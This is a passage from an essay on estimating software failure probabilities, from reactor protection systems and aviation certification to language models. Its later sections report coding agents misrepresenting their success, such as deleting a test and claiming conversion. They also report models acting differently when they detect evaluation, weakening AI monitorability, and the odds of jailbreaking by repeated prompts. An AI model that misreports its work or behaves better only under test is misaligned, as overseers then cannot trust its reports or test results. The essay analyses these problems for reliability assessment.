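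Littlewood and Strigini consider the example a textbook misuse of statistics. A proper test would sample from all the dates on which the program will be used. About one day in 1,461 is a 29 February, so a tester who set the clock to 4,400 random dates would have about a 95% chance of finding the fault, though a tester who thought of leap years would need to try only a single date.

The 35,040 hours are also less impressive than Daniels and Tudor suggest. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour requires 300,000 failure-free hours. But nine copies running side by side would reach that total in the same four years, and all nine would fail on the same day.

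This supports another of Daniels and Tudor's arguments, that a million copies running for an hour each are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. Ladkin disagrees, and thinks a million trials on one copy are the same, or very nearly the same, as one trial on each of a million copies. He is right if every trial begins with a reset. For programs that run continuously he recommends models such as the Poisson process, but the Poisson process also assumes that failures in different hours are independent. Failures in copies that share a calendar are not independent, and an hour's run may be too short to fill a counter.

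### Thirty years of service

Instead of using failure rates, Daniels and Tudor propose developing software to DO-178B or DO-178C, with more use of formal methods, which check software by mathematical proof. When they wrote, 27,012 commercial jets were in service, and they report that no aircraft had been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly. They conclude from nearly 30 years of experience that meeting the standard's objectives is sufficient for certifying aircraft software.

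But this record leaves out accidents in which the software correctly implemented unsafe requirements, and Daniels and Tudor give several examples. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993, partly because its requirements delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing gear legs registered weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software responded to a failed sensor by pushing the nose down, as its requirements specified. Daniels and Tudor call requirements the weak link, so the service record supports only a narrow claim about correct implementation. It does not show that software developed this way is safe for its intended use, though they say their approach can provide evidence of this before the software enters service.

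Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record is extraordinarily impressive and that some aircraft systems may have achieved ultra-high reliability. But people know this only after a great deal of flying, whereas regulators need evidence before a new system enters service. They add that an argument from 30 years of experience is itself statistical, and that Daniels and Tudor state it in a "rather hand-waving manner".

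To make the argument properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems developed to the standard had achieved a failure probability of one in a billion, and that the standard was the reason. They could then estimate the probability that the next aircraft type would achieve it too. Suppose 50 comparable types had complied with the standard and all had met the target. At 95% confidence, the chance that the next one misses it could still be as high as about 6%. Littlewood and Strigini expect such an estimate to leave too high a probability of a catastrophe during the type's lifetime. They would still use it as a starting point, which successful testing and operation could improve.

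Daniels and Tudor support their case for formal methods with a 2018 trial at Warwick University on six automotive functions, in which the organisers planted 48 errors. Human reviewers, an existing tool and a formal tool from D-RisQ, where Tudor works, all found the 48 errors. The D-RisQ tool also found an error that nobody had planted, and it was 60–80% faster. The trial is evidence that the tool saves time, but it does not show how often software that passes such checks still fails in use.

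### Where the two sides part

People disagree about sampling partly because they have different systems in mind. Steve Tockey, who followed the thread with Jensen as an observer, thought that nobody could currently assess whether a sample of test inputs fairly represented the inputs of a non-trivial program. Ladkin is more confident about nuclear plants, where engineers have decades of experience of the environment, but much less confident about operating systems. In a message to the mailing list titled *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal*, Ladkin (2022) called the warning against misusing statistics apt, though the article disappointed him. The next day he wrote that the conditions for many techniques are often difficult to assure in practice, and that a close look at software as complex as Linux tends to show that it is far from meeting them.

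Deliberate attacks are hard for both sides to account for. Daniels and Tudor mention hidden functions that a malicious programmer sets to run under chosen conditions. Ladkin replies that if those conditions arise at random, the usual models already include the resulting failures, but he concedes that modelling is difficult if they don't.

On independence, both sides accept the Bernoulli model for a simple device that resets after each demand and reject it for a counter that nobody resets. They disagree about how common suitable programs are. Daniels and Tudor say that the assumption of constant probability is unwarranted in most cases, while Ladkin says that engineers can very often justify it, but neither side offers a count. Jones complained that nobody has the real-world data to show which statistical techniques work for software, so it is "opinions all the way down". Ladkin answered that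 facts can settle some questions of probability, as when people test a puzzle about a game by playing it. Predictions about safety-critical software are harder to check because it seldom fails.

The objections and the replies differ most over whether good development practice can replace measurement. Littlewood and Strigini (2014) noted that failure concerns software in execution, whereas assurance consists largely of examining requirements, specifications and code. Nobody expects this examination to find faults, and any it found would cast serious doubt on the development process. It is therefore not obvious how the examination supports a claim about the probability of failure.

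Ladkin gives a practical case against relying on development practice alone. A colleague's company makes sensors for industrial processes, and their software has not caused a failure in decades. The company wrote it before the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, so it did not use the methods in that edition. To use the sensors in a new safety-critical application, the company would nominally have to rewrite the software, replacing a program that has a long successful record with one that has almost none. Ladkin thinks keeping the old program would be more sensible, but somebody has to evaluate its record statistically to justify that.

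Littlewood and Strigini concede that statistical evaluation cannot confirm ultra-high dependability before a system enters service, and Daniels and Tudor cite their 1993 paper on this point. But Littlewood and Strigini object when critics reject statistical methods much more generally, because many systems have lower dependability targets, including some safety-critical ones such as the protection system of the Sizewell B reactor.

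## What the argument allows one to claim, from reactors to AI systems

A regulator who accepts that software has a failure probability still has to estimate it. The simplest evidence is a long run of demands without a failure. A program with a pfd of *p* handles *n* independent demands without failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.001, this probability falls to 1% at 4,603 demands, so passing a test of that length supports a pfd below 0.001 with 99% confidence. Supporting a pfd below 0.0001 with the same confidence takes about ten times as many demands.

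The calculation also requires test demands that match real use and, as Bishop and colleagues put it, a perfect *oracle*, the person or program that judges each response.

### Sizewell B

The Sizewell B reactor has a computer-based primary protection system and a simpler secondary one without software, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary system was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 0.0001. During licensing in the early 1990s, according to Bishop and colleagues, nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. The evidence included the quality of the development process, testing and analysis of the finished code. A review of the safety case for the whole plant then found that 0.001 was sufficient, partly because engineers could make a stronger claim for the secondary system.

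The regulators accepted the primary system on the revised figure of 0.001, still relying on qualitative evidence. Statistical testing later supported that figure with high confidence, but only after they had licensed the reactor. Bishop and colleagues add that nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors had been in 0.001, or how far their confidence in 0.0001 had fallen short.

Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe the plan for such a test in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. They do not name the reactor, but the details fit Sizewell B. The utility company volunteered to run the test, separately from the licensing process. It owned a simulator that could produce realistic sequences of sensor readings, and the plan was to present 5,000 demands and see no failures.

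A regulator would not license software with a known fault, so if the program failed partway through the test, the developers would have to fix it and start again. Repeating the same test gives the program no credit for its earlier successes, which looks cautious, but it also ignores the evidence from the failure. A program with a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 has a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, so it would eventually pass even if nobody repaired anything.

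Littlewood and Wright's rule counts all the demands so far, including those before a failure. With a uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure are enough. The required total rises to 6,635 with one failure and 8,402 with two. A program that fails on its 1,000th demand must therefore handle 5,635 more without failing, which is a harder test than the original 4,602. If it fails on the 4,602nd, it needs only 2,033 more. The rule does not allow for a repair that introduces a new fault. Littlewood and Wright say that accounting for this would need further assumptions.

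### What 99% confidence leaves out

It is tempting to treat a program that has passed as if its pfd were known to be 0.001 at worst. Littlewood and Wright call this dangerously misleading, because there is still a 1% chance that the pfd lies somewhere between 0.001 and 1. They prefer to ask how likely the program is to survive the demands it will actually meet. With their uniform prior, a program that has handled *n* demands without failing will handle the next *m* with probability

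(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

The same test result may be ample for one use and nearly worthless for another, depending on how many demands the software will face. After 4,602 successes, the chance of another 4,603 is exactly one half. But a reactor protection system with the same record that faces one demand a year for 40 years has about a 99% chance of handling all 40.

A uniform prior is a convenient assumption that few experts would recognise as their own belief. Bishop and colleagues ask what follows if an expert will state only one thing, a doubt *x* that the pfd is below some figure *y*. They take the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits this statement. The expert's confidence, 1 − *x*, all goes on a pfd of exactly *y*, and the doubt all goes on a pfd of 1, a program that always fails. The probability of failure on the next demand is then

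(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

Suppose the expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.00001. The bound is 0.01 + 0.00001 − 0.0000001, or about 0.01, which is a thousand times worse than the expert's figure. To guarantee 0.001 from a claim of 0.0001, the expert would need 99.91% confidence. Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers argue for a very strong claim and then, to be on the safe side, treat a weaker one as certain. The formula supports this practice, but the weaker claim may have to be much weaker, because the guaranteed figure can never be smaller than the expert's doubt about the original claim.

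If an expert is 99% confident that the pfd is below 0.0005, the bound is about 0.0105 before any testing. It drops to 0.00057 after only 50 demands without failure, because even one success rules out a program that always fails. More testing brings the bound closer to 0.0005 but never below it, unless the expert also gives some probability to the program being perfect.

The bound covers a single demand. Bishop and colleagues warn against multiplying it to predict the outcome of a long run of demands, because a different set of beliefs may be the most pessimistic for a long run. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025), also at City, have since derived worst-case probabilities that software will operate without failure.

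### One failure in a billion hours

For a system that runs continuously, the corresponding calculation uses hours of operation. To claim fewer than one failure in a billion hours with 99% confidence, a tester needs about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. That would take more than 500,000 years with one copy of the system, or more than 500 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same obstacle in 1993 by a Bayesian route. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing should give it an even chance of running for another *t*₀ without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of evidence. They did not think it absurd to require a rate as low as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft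 has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other evidence that might close the gap. One option is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that one can act when the other fails. If each has a pfd of 0.001 and they fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1% are hard, and that each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each still has a pfd of 0.001, but both now fail on one demand in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. In experiments that they cite, adding the second version improved reliability, but by much less than independence would give.

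Passengers nevertheless board new types of aircraft. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer an explanation of why that might be reasonable. Let *q* be the probability that the software has no faults of the kind that matters, and *p* its pfd if it does have one. It survives *n* flights with probability

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This probability never falls below *q*, however large *n* becomes. If development and checking justify a *q* of 0.99, the software has at least a 99% chance of running without failure for the lifetime of every aircraft of the type, which may be 100 million flights or more. The remaining 1% still has to be addressed, and a thousand or so test flights are too few to do that for a whole lifetime. They may be enough for the first six months with a small fleet. If those six months pass without a failure,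 they help justify the next six with a larger fleet.

Rushby and colleagues think this describes how aircraft certification already works, and they proposed experiments to test whether the numbers hold up and whether certifiers find the account plausible. The account's weak point is *q*, which they suggested estimating by asking certifiers or by counting how many certified systems had never failed. They acknowledged that both approaches have weaknesses.

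The limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing somebody can pay for. Engineers sometimes cite the 1993 paper as setting this limit at 0.0001 or 0.00001, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never said this. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more in such tests. If an assessor sees ten million passes but thinks there is a 1% chance that the oracle cannot recognise a failure, the assessor must also accept a 1% chance that the passes are no evidence of reliability. Requirements have meanwhile become stricter. Sizewell B needed a pfd of one in ten million for its protection systems taken together, and by 2011 a proposed British reactor needed one in a billion.

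### A neural network as a program

A neural network calculates its output from its input and its *weights*, the numbers adjusted during training. Once the weights are fixed, and if nothing in the calculation is random, the network is as deterministic as the shutdown program. Littlewood's argument therefore applies to it without change, though other people developed the AI applications described here.

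Language models usually add some randomness of their own. At each step the model calculates probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the software uses them to pick one at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. The pfd formula stays the same except that v(*x*) becomes the proportion of runs on which the input *x* leads to a failure, instead of being 0 or 1. Tudor's objection that only the environment is random does not apply to a model used in this way.

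The formula also applies when nobody has found a faulty line of code. A neural network has a failure set even though an engineer can't point to a wrong branch in it.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it will complete the next *n* tasks without failure, where the tasks are independent draws from an operational profile. Each task counts as either a success or a failure. For a single task, the failure probability is one minus the reliability, so this is the definition that Littlewood and his colleagues use for reactors, applied to a language model.

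The method leaves out long conversations and agents (AI systems that work through many steps using tools). In both, one task can affect the next through the system's memory or its tools, as with the overflowing counter. This is a large omission, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body, reports that developers increasingly deploy AI systems as agents. An assessor could treat a whole session as one demand, as Ladkin and Littlewood do with programs that restart at intervals, but would then have fewer and longer demands to learn from.

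Zhang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research organisation, counted failures in this way in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by announcing that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not convert. If the sessions were independent, a sample of this size would fix the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. Sampling error would then matter less than whether another company's sessions resemble these and whether its engineers would count the same failures as serious. At 2% per session, an agent has about a 13% chance of completing 100 independent sessions without such a failure.

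### Confidence in an AI safety case

Some AI developers and regulators want to use safety cases, as the nuclear industry does. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) tried to quantify confidence in a safety case for the claim that a model could not help with a harmful cyberattack. They used Assurance 2.0, which Littlewood's co-authors Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building such cases.

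They found it hard to express confidence as a number, but trying to do so improved the safety case. For the individual claims at the bottom of the argument, they used a Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see one another's answers and revise their own. They used language models in place of all the human experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but an error common to the models could produce the same wrong number every time.

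Arguing that a model cannot do something is more like claiming perfection than claiming a small pfd. The *x* + *y* − *xy* bound still applies, and it reduces to *x* when *y* is zero. An assessor who is 95% confident in the inability can therefore guarantee only that the chance of harm on the next attempt is at most 5%. The abilities of AI models also change quickly, so evidence that one model cannot do something is weak evidence about the next model.

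### Changing users and hostile users

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) draws directly on Littlewood's work. It cites Littlewood and Wright's stopping rules, IEC 61508 and several later papers on conservative estimates. Its title is close to what Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 about software in different environments. However, the differences between users may be much larger for a language model, because people use it for almost anything.

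Suppose a model gets 2% of legal questions wrong and 0.1% of everything else. Someone who asks about the law 5% of the time would get a wrong answer to about one question in 500, while a lawyer who does so 80% of the time would get one to about one question in 60. A published average would mislead them both, and either might change their habits next month, which would change their failure rate.

"Wrong" also needs a definition. A reactor either shuts down or does not, but a language model may give a partly right answer or decline to answer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* cites research that separates correct, incorrect and avoidant responses, and takes it as a reason to state what counts as a failure and to check the accuracy of the oracle. If a lawyer counts a refusal as a failure and a regulator counts it as a success, they can calculate very different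 pfds from the same records.

Hostile users are harder to allow for. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in a million of the prompts an attacker's program generates, an attacker who tries a million different prompts has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. Once the attacker publishes that prompt, the old operational profile no longer applies. When the model samples its outputs at random, an attacker can also succeed by repeating a single prompt. If a prompt works on 1% of attempts, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one success. A low pfd in ordinary use is still worth having, but it does not measure resistance to attack.

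### Models that recognise tests

A reactor protection program behaves the same way on simulated inputs as on real ones, provided that the simulator is good enough. But some AI models respond to signs that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

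A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a more specific figure from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. An assessor needs to know both to correct a test result.

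Two experiments suggest that no single correction will work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

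Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. At OpenAI, they compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially. The line peralice added also hinted at the test's purpose, so the two results may be compatible.

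This is consistent with the pfd formula, because any sign of a test is part of the input, but it affects what the tester has sampled. If a model classifies all 4,603 test demands as tests and handles them correctly, the tester has evidence only about demands that look like tests, and real demands may not look like tests. A larger test does not help. If Fable 5.2 behaved in use as it did without the added line, a tester who always included the line would only measure the 7% rate more precisely, while the rate in use stayed at 34%.

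### Evidence from real use

One remedy is to collect evidence while the model is in deployment. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Records from real use have the right operational profile, at least for the recent past, and a model that receives a million requests a day would handle 4,603 in under seven minutes. A developer could also copy the aviation approach by releasing a model to a few users first and to more as the record grows.

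The difficulty is then finding an oracle. Nobody can read a million answers a day, so developers often use one AI model to check another's actions and reasoning. The same cases may be difficult for both models, as they are for two versions of a program, and the checker will then miss some of the failures that matter. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A record with no detected failures might then mean either that the model is behaving well or that its misbehaviour has become harder to detect.

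Updates are a further problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do to a program's reliability. Retraining can change a network's behaviour on inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so a cautious assessor would restart the count of failure-free requests with each new version. This is practical for modest claims. At a million requests a day, supporting a claim that the pfd is below one in a million takes less than five days without a failure. Supporting a claim of below one in a billion would take more than twelve years, and the developer would almost certainly have replaced the model long before then.
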